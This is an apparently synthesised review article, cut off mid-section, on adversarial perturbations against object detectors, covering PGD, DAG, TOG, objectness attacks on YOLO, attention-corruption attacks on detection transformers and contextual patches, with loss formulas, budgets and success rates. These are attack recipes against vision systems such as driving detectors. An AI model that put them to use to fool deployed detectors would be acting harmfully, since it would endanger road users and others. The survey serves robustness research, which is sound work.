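# Contextual and multi-target adversarial perturbations against object detectors

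## Object detectors and adversarial perturbations

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that finds and names the objects in an image. Unlike an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, a detector returns a list of objects with their positions, perhaps two cars, a person and a traffic light for a street photograph. Automated vehicles, surveillance cameras and industrial inspection rely on such lists. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, usually a very small one, computed to make the network's output wrong. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, date the discovery to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the effect in image classifiers. Detectors turned out to have the same weakness, and they give an attacker more to falsify because their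 output contains positions and several labels.

### From pixels to a list of boxes

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents each detection as five values: two coordinates for the top-left corner of a rectangle (the bounding box), the rectangle's height and width, and a class label. For every candidate box, the network computes a score for each class, and the highest score determines the label. A box that scores 0.85 for "dog", 0.10 for "cat" and 0.05 for "horse" is labeled "dog". Some detectors also compute an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. A detection's reported confidence is the highest class score or, where there is an objectness score, usually the product of the two.

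A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first runs the image through a convolutional network (the backbone) to produce a grid of features. A region proposal network then scores many predefined rectangles of different shapes and sizes, called anchor boxes, and passes on those that probably contain an object. In the second stage, another network adjusts each proposed box and assigns it a class. One-stage detectors, including SSD, RetinaNet and most of the YOLO family, skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes directly from the feature grid. A few, such as FoveaBox, also work without anchors.

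The transformer family began with DETR, the Detection Transformer. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, break it into three parts. A backbone produces the feature grid, which DETR flattens into a sequence of tokens, one per location. An encoder then updates each token by self-attention, which computes that token's weights over all locations and mixes their features accordingly. A decoder applies a fixed number of learned queries to the encoder's output, and each query yields either one labelled box or nothing. Later members of the family, such as Deformable DETR and DINO, reduce computation by letting each location draw on only a few sampled points.

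Transformers now hold the best scores on the main detection benchmarks, according to Jayasundara and colleagues. Much of the research on contextual attacks predates their lead and used convolutional detectors for testing. For instance, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) used Faster R-CNN, Libra R-CNN, RetinaNet and FoveaBox in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*. The percentages they report may not hold for a transformer.

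### Overlap, clean-up and average precision

To decide whether a predicted box is right, researchers compare it with a box that a person drew, called the true box. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. A prediction usually counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted one is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67, which meets the threshold. With a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 5,000 over 15,000, or 0.33, which is too low.

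A detector's raw output contains far more boxes than there are objects, and two filters remove the excess. The confidence threshold removes weak candidates. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector with candidates at 0.92, 0.55 and 0.30 reports the first two. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. Within each class, it keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Suppose three "dog" boxes have confidences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the 0.90 box overlaps the 0.80 box at an IoU of 0.7 and the 0.60 box at 0.1. With an IoU cut-off of 0.5, non-maximum suppression deletes the 0.80 box but keeps the 0.60 box, which presumably marks a second dog. DETR does not need non-maximum suppression, because its training pairs each true object with exactly one query.

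Because suppression is applied to each class separately, a "dog" box and a "cat" box around the same animal can both remain after it. An attack that aims to change a label can therefore add a false label without removing the true one.

The standard measure of a detector's quality is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. To get the average precision for dogs, all "dog" detections in a test set are sorted by confidence, and precision is plotted against recall going down the list. The average precision is the area under that curve. If the test set has two dogs and the detector reports three, which in order of confidence are right, wrong and right, then precision is 1 when recall reaches one half and 2/3 when recall reaches 1. Computed in the simplest way, the area is 0.5 × 1 +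 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. If the average precision for cats is 0.57, the mAP over the two classes is 0.70.

Papers usually report mAP as a percentage, but they differ in how strict a match they require. Cai and colleagues use an IoU threshold of 0.5, and their four detectors score between 77.7 and 79.0 on PASCAL VOC images. Results on the COCO dataset are customarily averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Jayasundara and colleagues list a standard DETR at 42.1 on that stricter scale and on harder images, so its score should not be used to rank it against the other four detectors.

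### PASCAL VOC and COCO

Most of the test images come from two collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO. PASCAL VOC, built up between 2005 and 2012, has 20 classes, such as person, car, dog, sofa and boat, and an average image contains 1.4 categories and 2.3 objects. COCO is much larger, and its makers assembled it with context in mind. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects, with an average of 3.5 categories and 7.7 objects per image. Detection papers use 80 of the 91 categories originally planned. The 2014 release left out the other eleven, some because there were too many instances (shoes, hats) and some because annotators could not label them reliably (street signs, windows).

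For a study of context, the share of images with only one category perhaps matters more than the averages. It is over 60 per cent in PASCAL VOC and 10 per cent in COCO, so most VOC images have no object of another class for a false label to clash with. Cai and colleagues dealt with this by drawing 500 test images from each dataset that contained two to six objects, so their VOC results cover only the dataset's busier images.

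To collect images for COCO, Lin and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone mostly returns portraits of dogs. The paired searches returned everyday scenes with many other objects in them. Counts of which classes appear together in COCO must partly reflect those searches, so they are only a rough guide to how often dogs and cars are found on the same street.

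### How an attacker computes a perturbation

If x is the image and δ is the perturbation, the detector receives x + δ. The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each colour channel, so with ε = 10, a value of 120 can become anything from 110 to 130. Many papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and write the budget as a fraction, so a budget of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031.

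The budget is an imperfect proxy for whether a person would notice the perturbation. Budgets of 8 or 10 are common, and papers routinely call the resulting changes imperceptible. Cai and colleagues use budgets from 10 to 50. At 50, a pixel value can change by a fifth of its range, which a careful viewer would very likely notice.

For a given perturbation budget, the damage to a detector depends almost entirely on the direction of the changes. Jayasundara and colleagues perturbed COCO images with a budget of 8. Random noise of that size lowered DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 39.9, while a computed perturbation of the same size lowered it to 0.97.

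The usual way to compute an adversarial perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established it as a benchmark for attacks and defences in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats it as the standard benchmark attack. PGD needs a loss function L, which measures how far the network's output is from a specified output. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇L, gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would increase the loss.

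An attacker who only wants the output to be wrong climbs away from the correct answer. An attacker who wants a particular false output, y′, goes downhill towards it:

δₜ₊₁ = Π [ δₜ − α · sign( ∇L(x + δₜ, y′) ) ]

Here t counts the steps and α is the step size. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α. The projection Π returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, which is ε away from the original value or at 0 or 255, whichever comes first. With α = 2 and ε = 10, a pixel value of 120 whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit after five steps and stays there. Cai and colleagues start from δ = 0 and allow at most 50 steps of size 2. The untargeted version replaces the minus sign with a plus and y′ with the true output. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of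 size ε.

The attacker's target y′ is a single label for a classifier, but for a detector it is a full set of boxes, labels and confidence scores. In the literature on contextual attacks, the choice of those labels and boxes is called an attack plan.

PGD may come close to finding the worst perturbation that the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images, and the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence for the networks they studied, which classified small pictures of digits and everyday objects, but most attack papers assume that it also holds for detectors.

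### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

*ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) sorts attacks on detectors into three types by goal. In a hiding attack, the detector misses an object. In a mis-categorisation attack, it gives an object a false label. In an appearing attack, it reports an object where there is only background. The object whose detection the attacker wants to change is called the victim object, and the false class is called the target label. Nguyen and colleagues call the same three goals "object vanishing", "miscategorization" and "object fabrication". They also list a rarer goal, which is to slow the detector by flooding non-maximum suppression with boxes.

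Some attack goals are harder to achieve than others. With full access to a Faster R-CNN detector and a perturbation budget of 10, a plain attack by Yin and colleagues on COCO images hid the object in 97 per cent of attempts, relabelled it in 93 per cent, and made the detector report a nonexistent object of a randomly chosen class in 78 per cent.

Full access of that kind is called white-box: the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack the attacker knows neither. Some black-box attackers may still submit images and look at what comes back, often hundreds or thousands of times, which takes time and can give them away. The zero-query setting of Cai and colleagues removes this too. The attacker sends one perturbed image and never receives any output. (Papers also speak of grey-box attacks, where the attacker knows, say, the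 design of a defence but not its weights.)

A zero-query attacker has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate detector, a model the attacker can inspect and compute gradients on, and hope that it also works on the unseen detector. This is called transfer, and success rates fall considerably when it is attempted. Cai and colleagues computed perturbations on Faster R-CNN with a budget of 10 and counted an attack as successful if the victim object took the target label and the whole list of detected labels still looked plausible. Their best zero-query method succeeded in 70.6 per cent of images on Faster R-CNN itself, but in only 23.2 per cent on RetinaNet, 27.4 per cent on Libra R-CNN and 28.2 per cent on FoveaBox. All four detectors have nearly the same accuracy on clean images, so a difference in quality is unlikely to explain the drop.

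### Why mean average precision is the wrong measure for a targeted attack

A fall in mAP may be enough for an attacker who only wants to make a detector worse, but it doesn't show whether a targeted attack produced the intended label. Suppose the attacker wants the detector to label a stop sign as a clock. If the detector misses the sign, the stop-sign class loses one correct detection. If it labels the sign as a clock or a kite, the stop-sign class loses the same detection and the clock or kite class gains a false one. Averaged over 80 classes and thousands of images, mAP can be identical for the clock and the kite, although only the clock is a success. Even if an attack worked perfectly on one object per image, mAP would mostly reflect the six or seven other objects in the average COCO scene, which the attack left unchanged.

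Even an extreme score, such as DETR's 0.97 under attack, could come from images in which every object has vanished or from images full of false boxes. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a paper on radar images, acknowledges that a drop in mAP lumps together vanished targets, false alarms and shifted boxes, and it also reports the share of missed objects and the number of false alarms per image. These measures separate hiding from appearing but don't show which false label an object took. For driving, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) argues that mAP exaggerates the danger of an attack because it also penalises boxes that have no bearing on safety.

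Work on targeted attacks reports a fooling rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated test of success, but the test differs between papers. The glossary of Akhtar and colleagues, written for classifiers, counts any incorrect prediction. Yin and colleagues count an attempt if the detector is fooled in the intended way. They separately report the share of those successes that also pass a context check, an automatic test of whether the detected objects belong together. Cai and colleagues combine both conditions in one rate.

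The plain relabelling attack of Yin and colleagues on PASCAL VOC fooled the detector in 97.0 per cent of attempts, but only 19.9 per cent of those successes also got past the check. Under the combined test, which requires both, the attack's success rate falls to about 19 per cent.

Because suppression treats each class separately, a detector can report both "stop sign" and "clock" at the same spot, which makes it unclear whether a relabelling attack has succeeded. *DETOUR* (2026), which concerns backdoors (faults that an attacker plants during training), would count this as a success, because it requires only that at least one predicted box has the target label and sufficiently overlaps a true object. *BadDet+* (2026), also on backdoors, adds a second measure of whether the false detection replaced the true one or appeared alongside it. The distinction matters because a driving system that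 receives both labels might still stop, and it applies equally to pixel perturbations.

### Two meanings of "multi-target"

The word "target" has several meanings in this field. In the glossary of Akhtar and colleagues, the target model is the network under attack, the target image is the clean picture the attacker alters, and the target label is the false class the attacker wants. "Multi-target" is ambiguous as a result, and authors use it for two unrelated things.

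"Multi-target" can mean an attack that changes how a detector labels several objects in a single image, which is more clearly called a "multi-object attack". In an example from Cai and colleagues, a scene contains a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign, and the attacker wants the detector to label the crosswalk as a boat. Boats and stop signs rarely appear in the same photograph, so the perturbation also changes the stop sign's label to water, and the resulting list of "person, boat, water" doesn't look suspicious.

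PGD starts afresh for every image and target label. An attacker can instead train a neural network, called a generator, to produce a perturbation in one pass. A simple generator works only for the target label it was trained on, so covering all 80 COCO classes would take 80 networks. A multi-target generator takes the desired label as an additional input, so one network can cover all the classes.

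An attack can change several objects without using a multi-target generator, and using one doesn't require changing several objects. For example, an attacker can relabel five objects with PGD and no generator, or use a multi-target generator to change one object and leave the rest of the scene alone.

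## How a perturbation hides, relabels or invents a detection

Projected gradient descent works with any loss, and a detector's training loss has separate parts for whether an object is there, where it is and what it is. The attacker's choice of which parts to use, and which false output to aim for, largely determines whether an object vanishes, takes a new label or appears where there is nothing. Researchers worked out most of the options between 2017 and 2022, on convolutional detectors that are now old. The success rates they reported are mainly of historical interest, but the losses are not obsolete, since an attack from 2025 on much newer detectors still optimises a detection loss.

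### Dense Adversary Generation

An early attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), treats detection as many small classification problems. Xie, Wang and colleagues tested it on Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017). Faster R-CNN's region proposal network passes a few hundred rectangles per image to a second stage, which classifies them. DAG gives each proposal a false label. It picks one random reassignment of classes per image, so all the dogs in a picture might become boats and all the boats sofas.

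The loss takes the raw score of a proposal's correct label lₙ, subtracts the raw score of its false label l′ₙ, and adds up the differences over all proposals:

L = Σₙ [ f(lₙ) − f(l′ₙ) ]

A proposal that scores 6 for the correct label, "dog", and 2 for the false label, "boat", adds 6 − 2 = 4 to L. If the perturbation changes those scores to 3 and 5, the same proposal adds 3 − 5 = −2. Lowering L therefore pushes the correct label's score down and the false label's score up.

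At each step, DAG sums the gradients of the proposals that the detector still labels correctly, scales the result so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5, and adds it to the image. The attack stops when no correctly labeled proposals remain or after 150 steps, and it needed 41 to 47 steps on average. The small steps keep the total perturbation low, although DAG sets no fixed limit on it.

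DAG's loss contains a target label, but its drop-out rule doesn't require the detector to output that label. If the false label for a dog is "boat" and the highest score moves to "horse", DAG treats the proposal as finished. This may be why later papers disagree about whether the attack is targeted. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) describes DAG as the first targeted attack on detectors, while *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists it as untargeted.

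Attacking only the proposal behind the reported box would not be enough, because the region proposal network also works from the perturbed image and passes on different rectangles, which the second stage may classify correctly. Xie and colleagues found that the usual 300 or so proposals were too sparse. They raised the IoU cut-off for non-maximum suppression in the proposal network from 0.70 to 0.90, which left about 3,000 proposals per image, and kept those that overlapped a true object at least slightly and had some score for its class. This set is so dense that almost any new rectangle lies within a few pixels of one already attacked, and the error carries over to it. The mAP fell further as they included more proposals.

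On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, DAG lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector from 69.1 to 5.9. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations before adding them to the images, the mAP was 68.7, so the damage came from the perturbations' spatial pattern, not their size.

### TOG and the detector's own training loss

DAG needs region proposals, which one-stage detectors don't have. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), short for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient", avoids this problem by using the detector's own training loss. The attacker chooses a false list of detections, O*, and changes the image until the detector's output is close to it.

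For YOLOv3, a one-stage detector from 2018, the training loss has four terms:

L = − Σ log Cᵢ (over candidates with an object) − λ Σ log(1 − Cᵢ) (over all other candidates) + box errors + class errors

Here Cᵢ is the objectness score of candidate box i, between 0 and 1, and λ is a fixed weight. Training assigns each true object to one candidate, and the box and class errors count only for those candidates.

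To make objects vanish, the attacker sets O* to the empty list. No candidate then has an object assigned to it, so three of the four terms disappear, leaving only −λ Σ log(1 − Cᵢ). Leaving λ aside, a candidate with an objectness of 0.9 adds 2.30 to this sum, and one with 0.1 adds 0.11. Minimising the sum pushes down every candidate's objectness, most strongly for the confident ones. The formula has no term for a particular object, so a successful attack removes every detection in the image.

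For mislabelling, O* keeps every detected box and changes only the class. The objectness and box terms keep the boxes in place while the class term changes the label. In one example, a stop sign becomes an umbrella. Chow and colleagues tested two choices of false class, the one with the second-highest score for that object ("most likely") and the one with the lowest ("least likely"). In a photograph of a person on a bicycle, the most-likely attack made the detector report a dog on a horse, and the least-likely attack made it report two buses, each with at least 95 per cent confidence. O* can in principle be any list of labels and boxes, so the same formula also covers an attack plan for a whole scene.

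Fabrication reverses the direction. In *TOG*, O* is the detector's normal output and the attack pushes the output away from it, so objectness rises where there is no object. In their later paper, Chow and colleagues instead push the output away from the empty list, which raises objectness everywhere. They reuse the earlier formula, almost unchanged, for what they call an untargeted attack, and its effects vary. On four sample photographs, it made Faster R-CNN report false objects in three and no objects in the fourth, which showed two cats. Neither version of fabrication lets the attacker choose what appears or where.

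With a perturbation budget of 8 and ten steps of size 2, Chow and colleagues measured the following mAP scores:

| Detector and dataset | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling (most likely) | Mislabelling (least likely) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet backbone, VOC | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone, VOC | 72.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| SSD, 300-pixel input, VOC | 78.1 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
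| SSD, 512-pixel input, VOC | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet backbone, COCO | 54.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 0.9 |

Every attack severely degrades every detector, but mAP makes the smaller differences hard to interpret. If an attack hides 90 of 100 dogs and the detector still finds the other ten with no false alarms, the average precision for dogs is about 0.10. Relabelling all 100 brings it to zero, whatever the new labels are. SSD's mAP of 9.9% under the vanishing attack may therefore mean that about a tenth of the objects were still detected. The lower mAP for least-likely labels doesn't mean that the attack produced those labels more easily.

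The later paper adds a success rate for each goal, but it defines success differently for each, so the rates are not directly comparable. A vanishing attack succeeds on an object if no box of any class remains in its place. Mislabelling succeeds if at least one sufficiently overlapping box has the target label, even if another box still has the true one. Fabrication succeeds on an image if the detector reports more objects than before.

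Chow and colleagues also compared TOG with DAG on the same Faster R-CNN detector, which had a clean mAP of 67.4. Untargeted TOG reduced the mAP to 2.6 in 1.7 seconds per image, and DAG reduced it to 3.6 in 8.0 seconds. DAG's perturbations were much harder to see. DAG altered about half of the pixels, while TOG altered almost all of them, and DAG's images scored 0.999 for structural similarity to the originals, against 0.862 for TOG's. A likely cause is TOG's sign function, which ignores the size of the gradient, whereas DAG scales its changes to that size.

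TOG also has a universal version, a single perturbation meant to make objects vanish from any image. Computing one for a YOLOv3 detector took eight hours, and adding it to a new image took about a millisecond. It was weaker than a perturbation computed for each image, and on the larger SSD detector it lowered mAP only from 79.8 to 46.2.

### Objectness as the weak point of YOLO

TOG's vanishing attack uses only the objectness part of the loss. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian (2022) tested how much the other parts contribute by attacking each part of YOLOv4's loss separately. They used KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and a set of COCO images with eight traffic classes. Each attack took ten gradient steps of size 1 to increase one part of the loss, with perturbation budgets from 2 to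 8.

With a budget of 8, attacking the box positions lowered the mAP on KITTI by 10.7 points from a clean score of 80.1, attacking the class labels lowered it by 9.6, and attacking objectness lowered it by 55.8. On the COCO traffic images, where the clean score was 66.1, the corresponding drops were 3.2, 3.6 and 47.1 points. On both datasets, attacking all three together lowered mAP very slightly less than attacking objectness alone. Even with a budget of 2, the objectness attack lowered the KITTI score by 42.6 points.

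Choi and Tian describe objectness attacks as "45.17% more effective" on KITTI. That figure is the difference between two drops in mAP, 55.83 points for the objectness attack and 10.66 for the attack it was compared with. The objectness attack therefore lowered mAP more than five times as much.

Their explanation is that the gradients for position and class point in different directions, so an attack on one does little to the other, while the objectness gradient lies between them. The evidence is a two-dimensional projection of attacked versions of a KITTI image, which they present as typical, and it is suggestive at best. A simpler reason to expect the result is that a YOLO detector multiplies objectness into the confidence of every box, so a change in objectness affects all classes at once.

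Increasing the objectness loss lowers the score where there is an object and raises it where there is none. Almost all of a YOLO detector's candidates are empty, so this attack is better described as inventing detections than as hiding them. The sample images in Choi and Tian show many false boxes under the objectness attack and far fewer under the other two. A car that receives this output is more likely to brake for an object that isn't there than to miss a pedestrian, though mAP doesn't measure which error is more common.

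The class-label attack's weakness also seems specific to the set-up. DAG uses only class scores, yet it brings Faster R-CNN below an mAP of 6. In the second stage of Faster R-CNN, "background" is one of the classes, so the class scores also determine whether a box exists. DAG also runs for up to 150 steps and pushes towards a particular false label, while Choi and Tian took ten steps away from the correct one.

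### Five candidate boxes

An invented example shows what hiding and relabelling each require. A detector has five candidate boxes, A to E, around one stop sign. Every pair of boxes overlaps by more than the IoU cut-off for non-maximum suppression, and the confidence threshold is 0.5. The table gives each box's highest-scoring class on the clean image and under four attacks.

| Box | Clean image | Only A attacked | All five lowered | Only C relabelled | All five relabelled |
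|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop sign 0.95 | stop sign 0.10 | stop sign 0.30 | stop sign 0.95 | clock 0.75 |
| B | stop sign 0.88 | stop sign 0.88 | stop sign 0.35 | stop sign 0.88 | clock 0.70 |
| C | stop sign 0.81 | stop sign 0.81 | stop sign 0.25 | clock 0.60 | clock 0.64 |
| D | stop sign 0.66 | stop sign 0.66 | stop sign 0.40 | stop sign 0.66 | clock 0.58 |
| E | stop sign 0.54 | stop sign 0.54 | stop sign 0.20 | stop sign 0.54 | clock 0.52 |
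| Output | stop sign (A) | stop sign (B) | nothing | stop sign (A), clock (C) | clock (A) |

On the clean image, suppression keeps A and deletes the other four boxes as duplicates. If the attack lowers only A's confidence, B survives suppression and the detector still finds the sign. To hide the sign, the attack must push all five boxes below the 0.5 threshold, because any box left above it, even E with its confidence of 0.54, would keep the sign in the output.

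Relabelling looks much easier, since one box is enough to get "clock" into the output. Suppression compares clocks only with other clocks, so C survives with a modest 0.60. But A survives too, and the detector reports a stop sign and a clock in the same place. This passes the mislabelling test of Chow and colleagues. To replace the true label, the attacker has to remove "stop sign" from all five boxes and also get "clock" above the threshold in at least one. That is everything hiding requires of the true label, plus a further condition. (Some detectors run suppression across all classes together. There, a clock box with the highest score of all would delete the overlapping stop-sign boxes, and winning that one comparison would be enough.)

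### Hiding and relabelling in practice

If the five boxes responded independently, hiding the sign would be far harder than getting one false label into the output. An attack that succeeded on each box 90 per cent of the time would hide the sign in 59 per cent of attempts (0.9⁵) and relabel at least one box in practically all of them.

The measured rates are very different. On PASCAL VOC, the plain attack of Yin and colleagues on Faster R-CNN, which took ten steps of size 1, succeeded in 98.6 per cent of hiding attempts, 97.0 per cent of relabelling attempts and 90.5 per cent of appearing attempts. On COCO the rates were 97.3, 93.1 and 78.1 per cent. Hiding succeeded if the victim object disappeared, relabelling if it took another label, and appearing if an object of the chosen class was detected in a background region. If hiding an object meant suppressing five independent boxes, each would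 have to be suppressed 99.7 per cent of the time to produce the hiding rate on VOC.

The likely explanation is that overlapping boxes share most of their pixels and features, so a perturbation that lowers one box's score tends to lower its neighbours' scores too. Requiring five boxes to fall is then not much stricter than requiring one. DAG relies on the same effect when it attacks 3,000 proposals so that the error carries over to rectangles it never attacked.

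Hiding an object also succeeds with a wider range of class scores than relabelling it. The detector reports nothing if a box scores 0.40 for "stop sign", 0.30 for "clock" and 0.30 for "background", because no object class reaches the threshold. A relabelling attack that produced the same scores would fail. Because Yin and colleagues chose the target labels at random, many of them must have been classes that look nothing like the victim object.

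The evidence for this ordering is limited. On VOC, the rates for hiding and relabelling differ by only 1.6 points, and both are close to 100 per cent, which leaves little room for a difference. The 4.2-point gap on COCO is more convincing. But all of these rates come from one detector design, and the TOG results on SSD could point the other way, because the vanishing attack left a higher mAP there than mislabelling did. Part of that difference arises because mAP drops to zero for any wrong label, but hiding may also be harder on SSD.

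Appearing is the hardest of the three goals in these experiments, and it also drops the most in the move to COCO, by 12.4 points against 1.3 for hiding. A relabelling attack starts from a region that the detector already treats as an object. An appearing attack may start from a patch of road where every object class scores close to zero, and it has to raise one particular class above the threshold there. The attacks on YOLO show that much of the difficulty comes from having to produce a particular class in a particular place. An attacker who doesn't mind what appears or where can fill an image with false boxes using a budget of only 4, and Choi and Tian did so without aiming to.

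### Attention attacks on detection transformers

The detectors in these experiments date from 2015 to 2020. The detection transformers that have since overtaken them lack region proposals, a dense grid of objectness scores and non-maximum suppression, so DAG and the objectness attacks have little to target. Perturbations computed on convolutional detectors also transfer poorly to transformers. However, transformers are no safer when the attacker has full access to them.

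Yahn, Tekin and colleagues presented AFOG, an attack designed for detection transformers, at ICCV 2025. Like older attacks, it optimises a detection loss, but it also learns a weight map that concentrates the perturbation on the most vulnerable parts of the image. According to Jayasundara and colleagues, ten steps with a budget of 8 lowered the mAP of a standard DETR on COCO from 42.1 to 4.1. DINO, a later transformer, fell from 56.8 to 7.3 with the large Swin-L backbone.

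Yahn and colleagues noticed that their attack collapsed the encoder's self-attention as a by-product. In August 2026, Jayasundara and colleagues made that collapse the objective. For each location, the encoder computes a row of raw scores, which a softmax function converts into attention weights that add up to 1. The attack selects the locations inside detected objects, creates a corrupted version of each row of raw scores, and perturbs the image until the real rows come close to the corrupted ones. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two and does not include boxes, labels or confidence scores.

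They tried four kinds of corruption, which are easiest to see on a row of three scores, say 4, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the location draws almost entirely on the first entry.

- Dispersion sets all the scores to zero, and each weight becomes 0.33.
- Re-ranking subtracts every score from the highest one, which gives 0, 3 and 4 and weights of 0.01, 0.27 and 0.72.
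- Permutation shuffles the scores at random.
- Peak suppression gives the highest score to the entry that had the lowest and sets the rest to the minimum, so the weights become 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96.

With the same budget and number of steps as AFOG, dispersion brought DETR down to an mAP of 0.97, re-ranking to 1.28, peak suppression to 2.48 and permutation to 2.58. DINO instead computes its attention weights over a few sampled points, but the same corruptions apply. Re-ranking was the most effective on DINO, reducing mAP to 1.44. Permutation was less effective than AFOG, leaving an mAP of 9.22.

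Jayasundara and colleagues found that the dispersion attack worked better on the raw scores than on the weights after the softmax. Attacking those weights left DETR with an mAP of 7.96, probably because the softmax weakens the gradients that reach the image. Attacking only the last of the six encoder layers worked as well as attacking all of them.

Larger and more accurate transformers offered limited protection. Jayasundara and colleagues ran the dispersion attack on two DETR models and on DINO with six backbones. Five of the six DINO versions scored between 4.0 and 5.8 under attack. The sixth used the EVA backbone, which has over a billion parameters, and had the best clean score of the group, 62.1. Its score fell to 11.6, nearly a fifth of its clean accuracy. AFOG left it at 12.2, so attacking attention directly has almost no advantage on the strongest model, and AFOG was marginally better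 against the ConvNeXt backbone. The attacks ran for only ten steps, and a longer one might well lower EVA's score further.

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself, because four quite different corruptions have the same effect and random noise of the same size has almost none. That doesn't quite follow, because the perturbation is added to the image and can change the attention scores only by changing the backbone features from which the encoder computes them. Those changed features might ruin the detections even if the attention weights stayed the same. Running the perturbed features through the encoder with the attention weights from the clean image would help to separate the two explanations.

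The attacker also can't choose the outcome. The attack destroys detections across the image, and because its loss contains no labels, it can't be used to relabel a stop sign as a clock or to leave the car next to it alone. An attacker who wants a particular false label from a transformer needs a detection loss that includes that label, as in TOG. The five-box arithmetic would also change, because DETR learns to use one query per object and produces few duplicates. That might make a single object easier to hide than on a convolutional detector, but the mAP scores for these attacks can't confirm it.

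## How detectors use the rest of the scene

The score that a detector gives a stop sign depends on pixels outside the sign, sometimes as far away as the other side of the image. An attacker can therefore change one detection by altering a different part of the image. This dependence comes from how modern detectors compute their features, and R-CNN, the ancestor of Faster R-CNN, did not have it.

### Receptive fields, shared features and attention

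R-CNN ran its network separately on each candidate region, so pixels outside a region could not affect that region's class scores. These separate runs made R-CNN slow, and it was less accurate than its successors. Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLO process the whole image once and compute every detection from the same feature grid.

Each value in that grid depends on an area of the original image called its receptive field. A 3×3 filter combines a grid cell with its eight neighbours, so each layer of such filters widens the receptive field by one cell on every side. In the first layer, where a cell is one pixel, this adds two pixels to the width. Deep in the network, where neighbouring cells may be 32 pixels apart, it adds 64. Six such layers add 384 pixels, nearly the full width of a 416-pixel image. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) write in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness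 for Object Detection* that the final receptive fields of most fast detectors span the whole image.

The self-attention in DETR, a detection transformer, covers all locations, so features from one corner of the image can reach an object in the opposite corner in a single layer. Deformable DETR and DINO attend to fewer points, but their backbones have already mixed features over wide areas.

In Cai and colleagues' terms, a detector uses context implicitly when the rest of the scene influences its features and, through them, its scores. This influence develops in training without anyone specifying it, because an object's surroundings help to predict its label. Explicit context is a separate table or model of which objects go together, such as a co-occurrence matrix, that a program can compare with the detector's output. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021), for example,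 uses a record of which classes appear together and of their relative positions and sizes.

Some defences fall between the two. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) describes an earlier check by the same group that explicitly modelled four kinds of relationship: spatial, between objects, between object and background, and between object and scene. However, its input came from the detector's internal layers, which tied it to one detector. The group's later check needs only the list of detected objects.

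### A patch in the corner

Saha and colleagues tested how far implicit context reaches in YOLOv2, using PASCAL VOC images. They used an adversarial patch, a small area whose pixels the attacker can set to any value, with no perturbation budget. The patch measured 100 by 100 pixels in a 416 by 416 image, just under 6 per cent of the area, and was always placed near the top-left corner. For each of the 20 classes, they kept only the images in which no object of that class touched the patch, and computed a patch to stop the detector from finding that class.

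The main attack left objectness alone and targeted the other factor in a box's confidence, the class probability. It maximised the cross-entropy loss for the chosen class c:

L = − Σᵢ log Pᵢ(c | object)

The sum runs over the grid locations of the true objects of class c. A "person" box with an objectness of 0.90 and a class probability of 0.95 has a confidence of 0.86 and adds 0.05 to L. If the patch lowers the class probability to 0.05, the box adds 3.00 and its confidence falls to 0.045, while its objectness stays at 0.90. The optimisation started from a black patch and ran for up to 250 steps per image.

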